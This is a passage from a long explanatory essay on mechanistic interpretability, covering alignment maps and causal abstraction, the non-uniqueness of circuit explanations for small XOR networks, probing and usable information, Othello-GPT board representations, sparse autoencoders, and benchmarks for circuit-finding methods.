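To see whether people could find such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the alignment map. They tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights from Pythia, a family made for research. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana.

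The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. If a swap reverses this variable, the model should switch its answer from one name to the other.

The map scored 100% on untrained models of every size, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers, but the result may be more troubling for the measure. A model with random weights probably still preserves a good deal of information about which names appeared where, and the trained map does the remaining computation. A score of 100% on such a model can't show that the model uses the algorithm.

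A more restricted map gave more sensible results. For the largest model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The score of a linear map, which can only mix activations in fixed proportions, followed the model's performance fairly closely and came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained.

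Sutter and colleagues found something similar with the pairs task, using a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the algorithm fitted the earlier layers much better than the last one, which suggested that the network held the results for each pair early on and had lost or combined them by the end. This difference between layers disappeared with flexible maps, which also reached over 80% on a network with random weights.

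But flexible maps don't succeed with every algorithm. One candidate for the pairs task copies the first item and does all the remaining work in a single step, and every kind of map scored about 50% on it. A flexible map trained on only 1,000 examples matched the algorithm on over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a suitable map exists, so the trained map was probably too small to represent it.

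### The dilemma

Researchers learn very little from a high score if they allow any map. A high score is more informative if they allow only linear maps, but a low score could then mean either that the network does not use the algorithm or that it does, but stores the intermediate values in a form that no linear map can pick out.

Linear maps are the right choice if networks represent things linearly, roughly as directions in the space of activations. The idea that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis, and much interpretability research relies on it. It has known exceptions in small networks. Csordás and others trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. Some of the networks stored a symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation along that direction, so the same symbol at different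 positions lay on one line. Geiger and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody had found a variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. That is some evidence for the hypothesis, but it is weaker because most of the searches used linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear representations, but say they can't formalize this intuition. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task by itself. They advise researchers to decide case by case. This is reasonable, but it leaves open what to do when there is no independent evidence about how a network stores the value.

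### How many explanations does one small network have?

Even very simple maps can leave too many candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked at networks small enough for them to list and test the possible explanations. They borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics, and call a standard of evidence identifiable if only one explanation can meet it.

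Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. They tried the two strategies researchers generally use.

One strategy is to first find the circuit that does the computation, then work out what algorithm it uses. Researchers tried this on a network that computes XOR. They tested every circuit in the network by removing everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, counting activations above a chosen cutoff as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation passed if its gates were consistent with the activations throughout the circuit. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

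The other strategy is to choose the algorithm first. For each of two candidate XOR algorithms, the study searched for groups of units that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. It found 159 ways to match values to groups, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed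 those layers' computation perfectly.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network could easily hold the same value in two places. Some of the readings also differ only in situations that never arise. For example, a certain unit computes OR under one reading and copies the first of its two inputs under another. The two operations give different outputs only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens in that circuit on any ordinary run.

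### Two readings of the same units

Other readings disagree about something real. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in a network of the same size. Two of them assign the following roles:

| Unit | One reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Left unit, first layer | 1 unless both inputs are 1 | 1 only if both inputs are 0 |
| Right unit, first layer | 1 only if both inputs are 0 | 1 unless both inputs are 1 |
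| Next unit | 1 if the inputs match | 1 if the inputs match |
| Output | opposite of the next unit | opposite of the next unit |

This is possible because the units in the first layer have more than two levels of activation. The left unit's activation is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when exactly one input is 1, and below −0.003 when both are 1. One reading uses the low cutoff, −0.003, for the left unit and a high cutoff for the right unit, and the rival reading does the reverse.

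The readings make the same predictions on all ordinary inputs but different predictions under an interchange intervention. Suppose we run the network on 0, 0 but replace the left unit's activation with its activation from a run on 0, 1. In both readings, the next unit is 1 except when the "unless both" unit is 1 and the "only if neither" unit is 0. On the first reading, both units in the first layer still count as 1 after the swap, so the next unit is 1 and the output should be 0. On the rival reading, the left unit now counts as 0 and the right unit as 1, so the next unit is 0 and the output should be 1.

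At most one of these predictions can be right. Both readings pass the circuit-first strategy's test because it covers only combinations of activations that occur on ordinary inputs, so the ambiguity is partly due to a weak test.

But interventions don't remove every ambiguity. The 159 placements in the main example had already passed an intervention test. In the network with the 24 readings, the algorithm-first search could place the value "at least one input is 1" in either of two units, and both placements scored 100%. The usual score tests one variable at a time, so swapping several at once might eliminate some of these placements. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out. This requirement is closer to the original idea of causal abstraction than the usual score is.

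### Should researchers allow only simple maps?

The natural response to Sutter and colleagues is to insist on simple maps. This is clearly right, though incomplete, because a list of answers for every possible swap would be enormous, and a rotation of a few hundred activations is too small to contain one.

But a simple map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. The XOR searches used about the simplest maps possible, assigning values to units or groups of units without mixing the activations first, and many candidates still passed. Méloux and colleagues also considered preferring the smallest circuit, but report that they couldn't single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments. They doubt that anyone should reject an explanation because it involves one more unit than a completely different rival.

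Preferring simple maps also needs a justification. If a researcher prefers linear maps because they are easy to work with, the results may reflect what is easy to find. A better reason is that the network's later layers start by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can easily use a value that lies along a direction. This supports preferring linear maps but not excluding all others, because several layers together can use values in more complicated forms.

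### Should an explanation have to work on new inputs?

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. Their example is a child who succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child checks each pair for a match and compares the results, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, this explanation was wrong or applied only to a narrower range of cases.

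Some of the suspicious maps fail the same test. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with entirely different names. If the map had found where the model records who is giving, it should have worked on the new names too.

Geiger and colleagues also cite some positive evidence from experiments on language models by Jing Huang and others. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a price lies between two numbers. The researchers used only linear maps to find the parts of the model that held the relevant variables. This helped them predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the question changed in an irrelevant way, such as giving the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

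I think this is the best of the replies, because a wrong explanation has a real chance of failing the test. But "new" has to mean more than "not in the training set". The maps that scored 100% on untrained models did so on sentences that weren't in their training set but used names that were, so their scores could easily have been mistaken for evidence of generalisation.

The reply is also of little help when there are no new inputs. XOR has only four inputs, and the rival explanations agree on all of them. Researchers can still try new interventions, as with the two readings above, but Geiger and colleagues say that if we only want to explain one precisely specified behaviour, it is hard to see what more we could demand than a match under interventions.

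### Could several explanations be right?

Explanatory pluralists think the world is too complex for one explanation to serve every purpose. A biologist and a chemist can give different explanations of why a muscle contracts without either being wrong. On this view, researchers shouldn't expect a network to have a unique explanation.

Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, although they designed their study to exclude its easiest cases by comparing only explanations that had the same aim and simplified the network in the same way. They mention a debate in which Makelov and others argued that some swaps change a model's answers by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control what the model does. The objection is much weaker if that is all someone wants from an explanation.

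Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as partly good news, because its proof gives a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm for its task. Many philosophers think this kind of control is the mark of a good causal explanation. But Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem revives the worry that implementation is trivial. They also note that the recipe may be too complicated for anyone to follow, which would make it a poor explanation in practice.

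Pluralism is plausible for explanations at different levels of detail. For example, one can say that a network adds numbers by combining waves without saying how its ReLU units double an angle. Pluralism is much less plausible for explanations that contradict each other. The two readings of the XOR circuit predict different outputs after the same swap, and these predictions can't both be correct, whatever purpose each reading serves.

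### What do the valid explanations have in common?

Another reply treats as fact whatever all the valid explanations share. The two XOR readings assign opposite roles to the units in the first layer, but in both, the next unit is 1 when the inputs match, and the output reverses that value. This part of the explanation holds even if nobody can decide between the readings. The rival accounts of modular addition also mostly agree about which frequencies matter.

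Researchers can sometimes check whether two models share an explanation without knowing what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two explanations as equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the behaviour, then measures how well a linear function can convert one model's activations into another's. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two probably share an explanation.

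The method was tested on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The test used six algorithms written for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored only 0.01. So the method seems to detect broad similarities as well as exact matches.

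Sun and Toneva also compared Pythia models with versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on the task of completing sentences about two people. Earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If a small model and a large one share an explanation, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

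This approach still depends on assumptions about representation. The comparison uses linear functions, so it could miss a shared algorithm if two models store its values in very different forms. What the valid explanations share also depends on which explanations count as valid. If any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for the task passes, and all they share is the right output for each input, which leaves no facts about mechanism. So the approach is useful once the allowed maps are limited, but it can't replace that limit.

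### Many true descriptions, or none?

There may be a fact about how the network works even if many explanations pass the tests, just as someone may have committed a crime even if ten suspects have no alibi. The XOR results show that certain tests are too weak to select one explanation. One of the explanations could still be true, or several could be, or none.

Several readings can be true together if they describe different aspects of the same activations. The left unit in the XOR circuit is above −0.003 unless both inputs are 1, and it is above 0.321 only if both inputs are 0. The readings conflict only over which of these cutoffs the rest of the circuit responds to. Both could be wrong about that, because the next unit's response might change gradually with the left unit's activation. In that case, no reading in terms of 0 and 1 would be right about every swap.

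The weights determine what happens after each swap, so rival readings don't show that there is no fact about which algorithm the network uses.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that a match under some reversible map is enough for implementation, at least when the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour. If so, the theorem implies that a network meeting its five assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. All these descriptions would be true, but we would learn hardly anything from them about the network beyond its inputs and outputs.

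A description becomes informative again once it specifies the kind of map. Of the networks that add three numbers, one has a unit that holds a + b. Another holds a + b as a mixture of two units, which a rotation can separate. In a third, the output copies a unit that holds the total, and the network matches the algorithm only if the map can write the answer into that unit. The weights determine which kinds of match each network has, whether or not anyone has looked for them, but people have to decide which kinds count as "using the algorithm".

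## If information can be read out of a network, does the network use it?

If an alignment map is complicated enough, it can carry out an algorithm's computation itself, and then even an untrained network seems to run the algorithm. Probing, a simpler and much more common method, has the same weakness. A researcher who suspects that a network represents some property of its input trains a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the network's activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't follow that the network computed the property or that this information affects what the network does.

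### A photograph already contains its label

A digital photograph of a horse is a list of numbers, and a good image classifier can get the word "horse" from them. The recognition happens in the classifier, not in the image file. Now suppose the first layer of a network just copies the pixels. A probe as powerful as the classifier could read "horse" off that layer, and we would learn nothing about the network.

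Later layers are no better in this respect. A network calculates its activations from the input alone, so they can't contain more information about anything than the input does. In information theory this is written

I(h(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where X is the input, h(X) is the activations in some layer, and Y is the property. I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, no layer is a better place to look for the object's name than the pixels.

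In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and others applied this reasoning to research on grammar in language models. They argued that researchers who want to measure the information in the activations should use the most powerful probe they can train, and that the activations never contain more information than the sentence itself. This seems right, but it means the amount of information can't be what researchers really want to know.

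### What a limited reader can get

A network's layers can't add information about the input, but they can change how hard that information is to extract. The philosopher David Kirsh argued in 1990 that information is explicit to the extent that a system can get at it and use it with little computation. For example, the numeral 35 makes divisibility by 5 explicit, because the last digit is enough to tell. The number is also divisible by 7, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to find out.

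*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns a similar idea into a formula. One of its examples is an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. The message has high mutual information with the plans, but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. The formula therefore measures information relative to a family of possible readers, V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

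H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for the best reader in the family when readers aren't given X, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty for the best reader when they are. A reader's uncertainty, in bits, is the average of −log₂ p over all cases, where p is the probability it gives to the right answer.

Suppose X is a pair of coin flips, each written as 0 or 1, and Y is whether they differ. Someone who can't see the flips can only give each answer a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A reader who can see the flips and compute anything is always certain and right, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose readers can only take a weighted sum of the two numbers and convert it into a probability. No weighted sum separates the pairs that differ from the pairs that match, so the best such reader still gives a probability of one half every time, and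 the usable information for this family of readers is 0.

Suppose a network calculates a third number, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The same limited readers can now get as close as they like to the full bit. For example, a reader that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 would get about 0.85 bits. The network has added no information about the flips, but it has made one bit usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the same point about decrypting a text. If the family includes every possible reader, usable information is the same as mutual information, so calculating the third number doesn't increase it.

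The measure depends on the choice of readers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about a property but little that is usable, because the code is highly nonlinear. The natural reader for measuring what the network could use is the rest of the network. Later layers start by taking weighted sums, which favours linear probes, just as it favoured linear alignment maps.

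### Random labels

Researchers also need to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing this with a control task, in which the probe must learn arbitrary labels. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Horse" might count as a preposition every time it appears, and "under" as a verb. No network could have learned these labels from language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which label.

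Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the random labels, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe is much better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read off the activations, because the first could have memorised most of its answers.

In experiments on the language model ELMo, probes with a hidden layer were much less selective than linear ones. The choice of measure also affected which layer seemed best at grammar, since probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but considerably more selective on its second.

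A selective probe can still find information that the network does not use. We could give the absolute-value network a third hidden unit, ReLU(x + 10), with an output weight of 0, so that the unit has no effect on the output. For inputs between −10 and 10, a linear probe could read the input exactly from this unit by subtracting 10, without memorising anything.

Trained networks contain information like this too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which models encoded linguistic properties that they didn't need for the task they were trained on. In another study from that year, a probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour. Neuroscientists have the same problem. When someone looks at an object, researchers can decode its category from activity in many parts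 of the person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

### Used, and capable of being wrong

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

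The last criterion separates representing something from merely carrying information about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. The temperature of each carries information about its surroundings, but only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature, so only the thermometer can be wrong.

Geiger and colleagues apply the three criteria to a small network that judges whether two pairs are alike. One part of the network carries information about whether the items in a pair match, and later parts use it. If that part is in its "match" state when the items differ, and this causes a wrong answer, it is natural to say that the part misrepresented the pair. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation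 explains anything by itself. A definition may not need the third criterion, but an error in the state that leads to the corresponding wrong answer is still useful evidence that the network relies on that state.

Research on whether language models have internal states for truth shows why the use criterion matters. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that these probes often picked up on things that merely correlated with truth in the training examples, and did not work reliably on other kinds of statement. They also argued that a state doesn't count as a belief unless it drives behaviour in the right way. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then used more varied statements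 and pushed the activations along the directions their probes had found. This made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is much better evidence that a model uses the information than a probe's accuracy is.

### Othello without a board

Board games are good for testing probes because the rules determine what a network could represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out which moves are legal requires knowing the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't include.

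In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, written as arbitrary symbols, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It could not have done this by memorising games. The researchers also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

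They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of the squares at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, probes with a hidden layer misclassified about 26%. This comparison serves much the same purpose as a control task, since it suggests that the probes were not working out the board by themselves. A more powerful probe might have done so, because it is easy to write a program that computes the board from the moves.

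To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that can't arise in a legal game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The researchers had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers tended to restore the original colour.

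The network seems to represent the board by Harding's criteria. Its activations carry information about the board, it uses that information, and after an intervention it predicts moves that are legal on the wrong board. A sceptic could object that the researchers created this error. The evidence would be more convincing if the network's own occasional illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe decodes.

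### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was inherently nonlinear. A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes on the same network got up to 99.6% of the squares right, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white.

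The two kinds of label are related in the same way as the coin flips. If m is 1 for my discs and −1 for yours, and t is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, then a disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, so a linear probe can't get the colour from them. It can still identify the empty squares, which make up about 53% of squares. If it identified all of these and guessed the colours of the rest, it would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, which is close to the measured figure.

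The new labels also made interventions much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the original method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the intervention.

Someone who had used only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network had no good representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that a network uses the categories that seem natural to people. They also doubt that it is always clear what counts as linear. If a unit's activation is the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the choice would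 not change the unit or its effects.

Even the "mine" and "yours" directions may not be the best description. There are 192 of them, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents, which treats the combinations as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has one vector for each square and one for each kind of content, and combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with about 57,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 98,000 for the separate linear probes. The square vectors also reflected the rows and columns of the board, although neither the network nor the probe was given the arrangement of the squares.

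The separate linear directions can be calculated from the new probe, so the two descriptions don't conflict. Interventions based on either kind of probe left almost no errors, so this experiment can't show which description is closer to how the network works. The argument for the newer description is that it explains why the 192 directions are related as they are.

### A board or a collection of rules?

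An accurate probe for the board doesn't show how the network works out the board, or whether the network always needs it. A 2024 post by Jennifer Lin and others, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that many of the network's units follow narrow rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one unit becomes active and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is only a small part of the general rule about trapping discs, and the network needs many similar units to cover the rest of the board.

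Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting a decision tree to each unit. Each tree predicts its unit's activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units.

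They tested the rules by setting units to zero. Suppose that, according to the rules, certain units detect when a move is legal because of discs along one diagonal. Disabling those units should affect the move's probability when that diagonal makes it legal, but not when a row does. Outside the central squares, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases where the units should have mattered, and in only 0.76% of the cases where they shouldn't. The tenfold difference suggests that the units do detect what the rules describe. But in most cases the network could still predict the move, so other parts must contribute too.

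These narrow rules are compatible with a representation of the board, since some of them update squares and others check squares to find legal moves. Better evidence against the board's importance comes from late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the 30th move on, the network sometimes settled on the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could be decoded. They suggest that it may have simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in the second half of the game, so it hadn't stopped using that representation altogether.

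Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested Othello networks by training them further on new tasks. In one test, the researchers gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on a small sample. If the network relied only on the board, it should give the same answer for two different games that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708, so learning Othello hadn't made it any more likely to treat identical boards alike. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often had mistakes that didn't change which moves were legal. The researchers conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the legal moves.

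This is a useful correction to the claim that such networks learn the game as people understand it. But the test shows what a network learns easily with further training, which isn't the same as what it used before. The activations may contain both the whole board and the order of the moves, and the new training may use the order. These networks were also weaker than Li and colleagues' network, with top predictions that were legal only about 90% of the time.

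The training data also matter. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount a 2024 study of a network trained on championship games. The network sometimes predicted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of the resulting games invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Championship players avoid most possible positions, so a network that learns from their games can do well with rules that fail in other positions.

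Cao and colleagues studied the network trained on random games and found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% near the end of a game. This is compatible with the much lower error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because that rate counts only the top prediction. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can detect from the activations whether a move was illegal and which rule it broke. They don't claim that the network uses this information. That would be surprising, because its training games contained no illegal moves, so training couldn't have rewarded it for detecting one.

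Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, are more confident that networks learn the board. They trained seven language models on Othello and report recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. They also report strong similarities between the models' board features. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network. Their findings are compatible with the evidence for partial rules, since a network can compute an accurate board using hundreds of special cases and sometimes find a legal move without using the board.

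### Features without a list of concepts

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks of looking for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to avoid this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is a list of activations, the sparse autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each number in f says how active one feature is, and each column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. There are usually many more features than numbers in x. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce

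‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the weight of the second term. People don't specify in advance which properties the sparse autoencoder should find, but they have to work out afterwards what the features stand for.

The results depend on the method. Robert Huben and others reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT, although linear probes can read nearly the whole board. Other researchers have since recovered more of the board. Cao and colleagues tested whether eight kinds of sparse autoencoder could help detect illegal moves. A randomly chosen illegal move was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time with the raw activations and 75% with the best sparse autoencoder. Only some of the eight kinds did better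 than the raw activations.

Many researchers hoped that larger and better sparse autoencoders would converge on a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete list of the basic properties that a network uses. Patrick Leask and others argued against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They moved features from large autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same model. Some of the features could replace similar ones in the smaller autoencoders. Others helped the smaller autoencoders reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, so the smaller autoencoders must have been missing some features.

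They also trained sparse autoencoders on the feature directions of other sparse autoencoders, and found that many features in large dictionaries broke down into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein was roughly a combination of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. So a larger dictionary adds missing features but also replaces simple features with combinations, and no size gives a list that is both complete and basic.

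The penalty on active features helps to explain why. Suppose a network processes pictures of coloured shapes and has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, all of length 1 and at right angles. For a red square, "red" and "square" are both active at 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary could instead have a single feature for red squares, pointing halfway between the two directions. That feature would reproduce the same activations with a value of √2, so the penalty would be only about 1.41λ. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary needs 100 features to cover every combination, compared with 20 to cover colours and shapes separately. The penalty therefore favours a "red square" feature in a large sparse autoencoder, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

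Hu and colleagues cite Leask's result as evidence that knowing a network's features isn't enough to determine its mechanism. They also cite 2026 work on sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network. The individual features differed between autoencoders, but the subspaces they occupied (the sets of directions they cover together) were reproducible. Similarly, both dictionaries for the coloured shapes describe exactly the same activations. To find out whether the network treats colour separately, a researcher could change "red" to "blue" and see whether the parts of the network that respond to squares still respond in the same way.

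## How often do the methods find what is there?

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can describe its activations with different features, so it would help to know how far to trust such methods. Researchers can test an interpretability method on a network whose mechanism they already know, to see whether it finds that mechanism. They can also try it on a network that has learned nothing, to see whether it still produces apparent findings.

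### Networks built to order

Even the modular-addition network makes a poor test, because researchers have revised their account of it more than once. *Tracr* (2023) avoids this problem with a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Researchers can then try an interpretability method on the transformer and compare the result with the program. However, nobody expects to compile a whole language model this way.

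Most of the weights and activations in compiled networks are also zero, and these networks never store several features in the same units, which trained networks often do. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits, 85 of them taken from compiled programs. During training, they made matching interchange interventions on the transformer and the program, and penalised the transformer whenever the results differed.

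This doesn't guarantee that the transformer uses only the intended circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the researchers want a unit a to do all the work. Training might produce this network:

a = 3x + 2, u = 5x, v = −5x, output = a + u + v

For x = 1, the output is 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. Copying a from a run with x = 4 gives 14 + 5 − 5 = 14, as the program requires. But copying u from that run instead gives 5 + 20 − 5 = 20, although u is supposed to have no effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the parts outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

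The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. The circuits may still not be exactly right, because setting parts outside them to zero sometimes changes the output. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

### What the search methods miss

Several programs search for circuits automatically. One of them, ACDC, goes through a network's connections and removes those that make little difference to the output. Faster methods estimate the differences from gradients. If a connection carries the value a on one input and a′ on another, they estimate the effect of swapping a for a′ on some measure m of the output as

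(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

This estimate can be badly wrong. If m = ReLU(a), a = −1 and a′ = 3, the true effect is 3, but the gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimate is 4 × 0 = 0. A variant using "integrated gradients" averages the gradient over the range from −1 to 3. The gradient is 1 for three quarters of that range, so this variant gives the correct estimate, 4 × 0.75 = 3.

Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC and the variant with integrated gradients did about equally well on 16 of their networks, while the simple gradient method did poorly. They also found a difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a method that had seemed about as good in an earlier comparison based on circuits people had found by hand. But gradients were unusually small in these networks, possibly because of their special training, so the benchmark may be unfair to some gradient-based methods.

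*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, includes a transformer with a known circuit as well as language models. The test on this transformer measured how often a method rates a connection in the true circuit as more important than one outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random ratings scored 0.44. Swapping each connection and measuring the exact effect scored only 0.28, although it was among the best methods on one of the language models. Because this method is slow, Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, which may have lowered its score. It also tests connections one at a time, and changing several together can have quite a different effect.

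The errors tend to be omissions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three fast methods on 16 InterpBench networks, and between 72% and 81% of their errors were true connections they missed. The two better methods made a little over two errors per network on average. So a connection that such a method reports in a small network is probably there, but the reported circuit may be incomplete.

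The methods may miss parts that matter because networks can compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which later parts of a language model partly made up for attention heads that researchers had removed, by an amount that varied between inputs. An important part could then look unimportant. Disabling a part can also make it look more important than it is. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region does.

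### High scores for the wrong circuit

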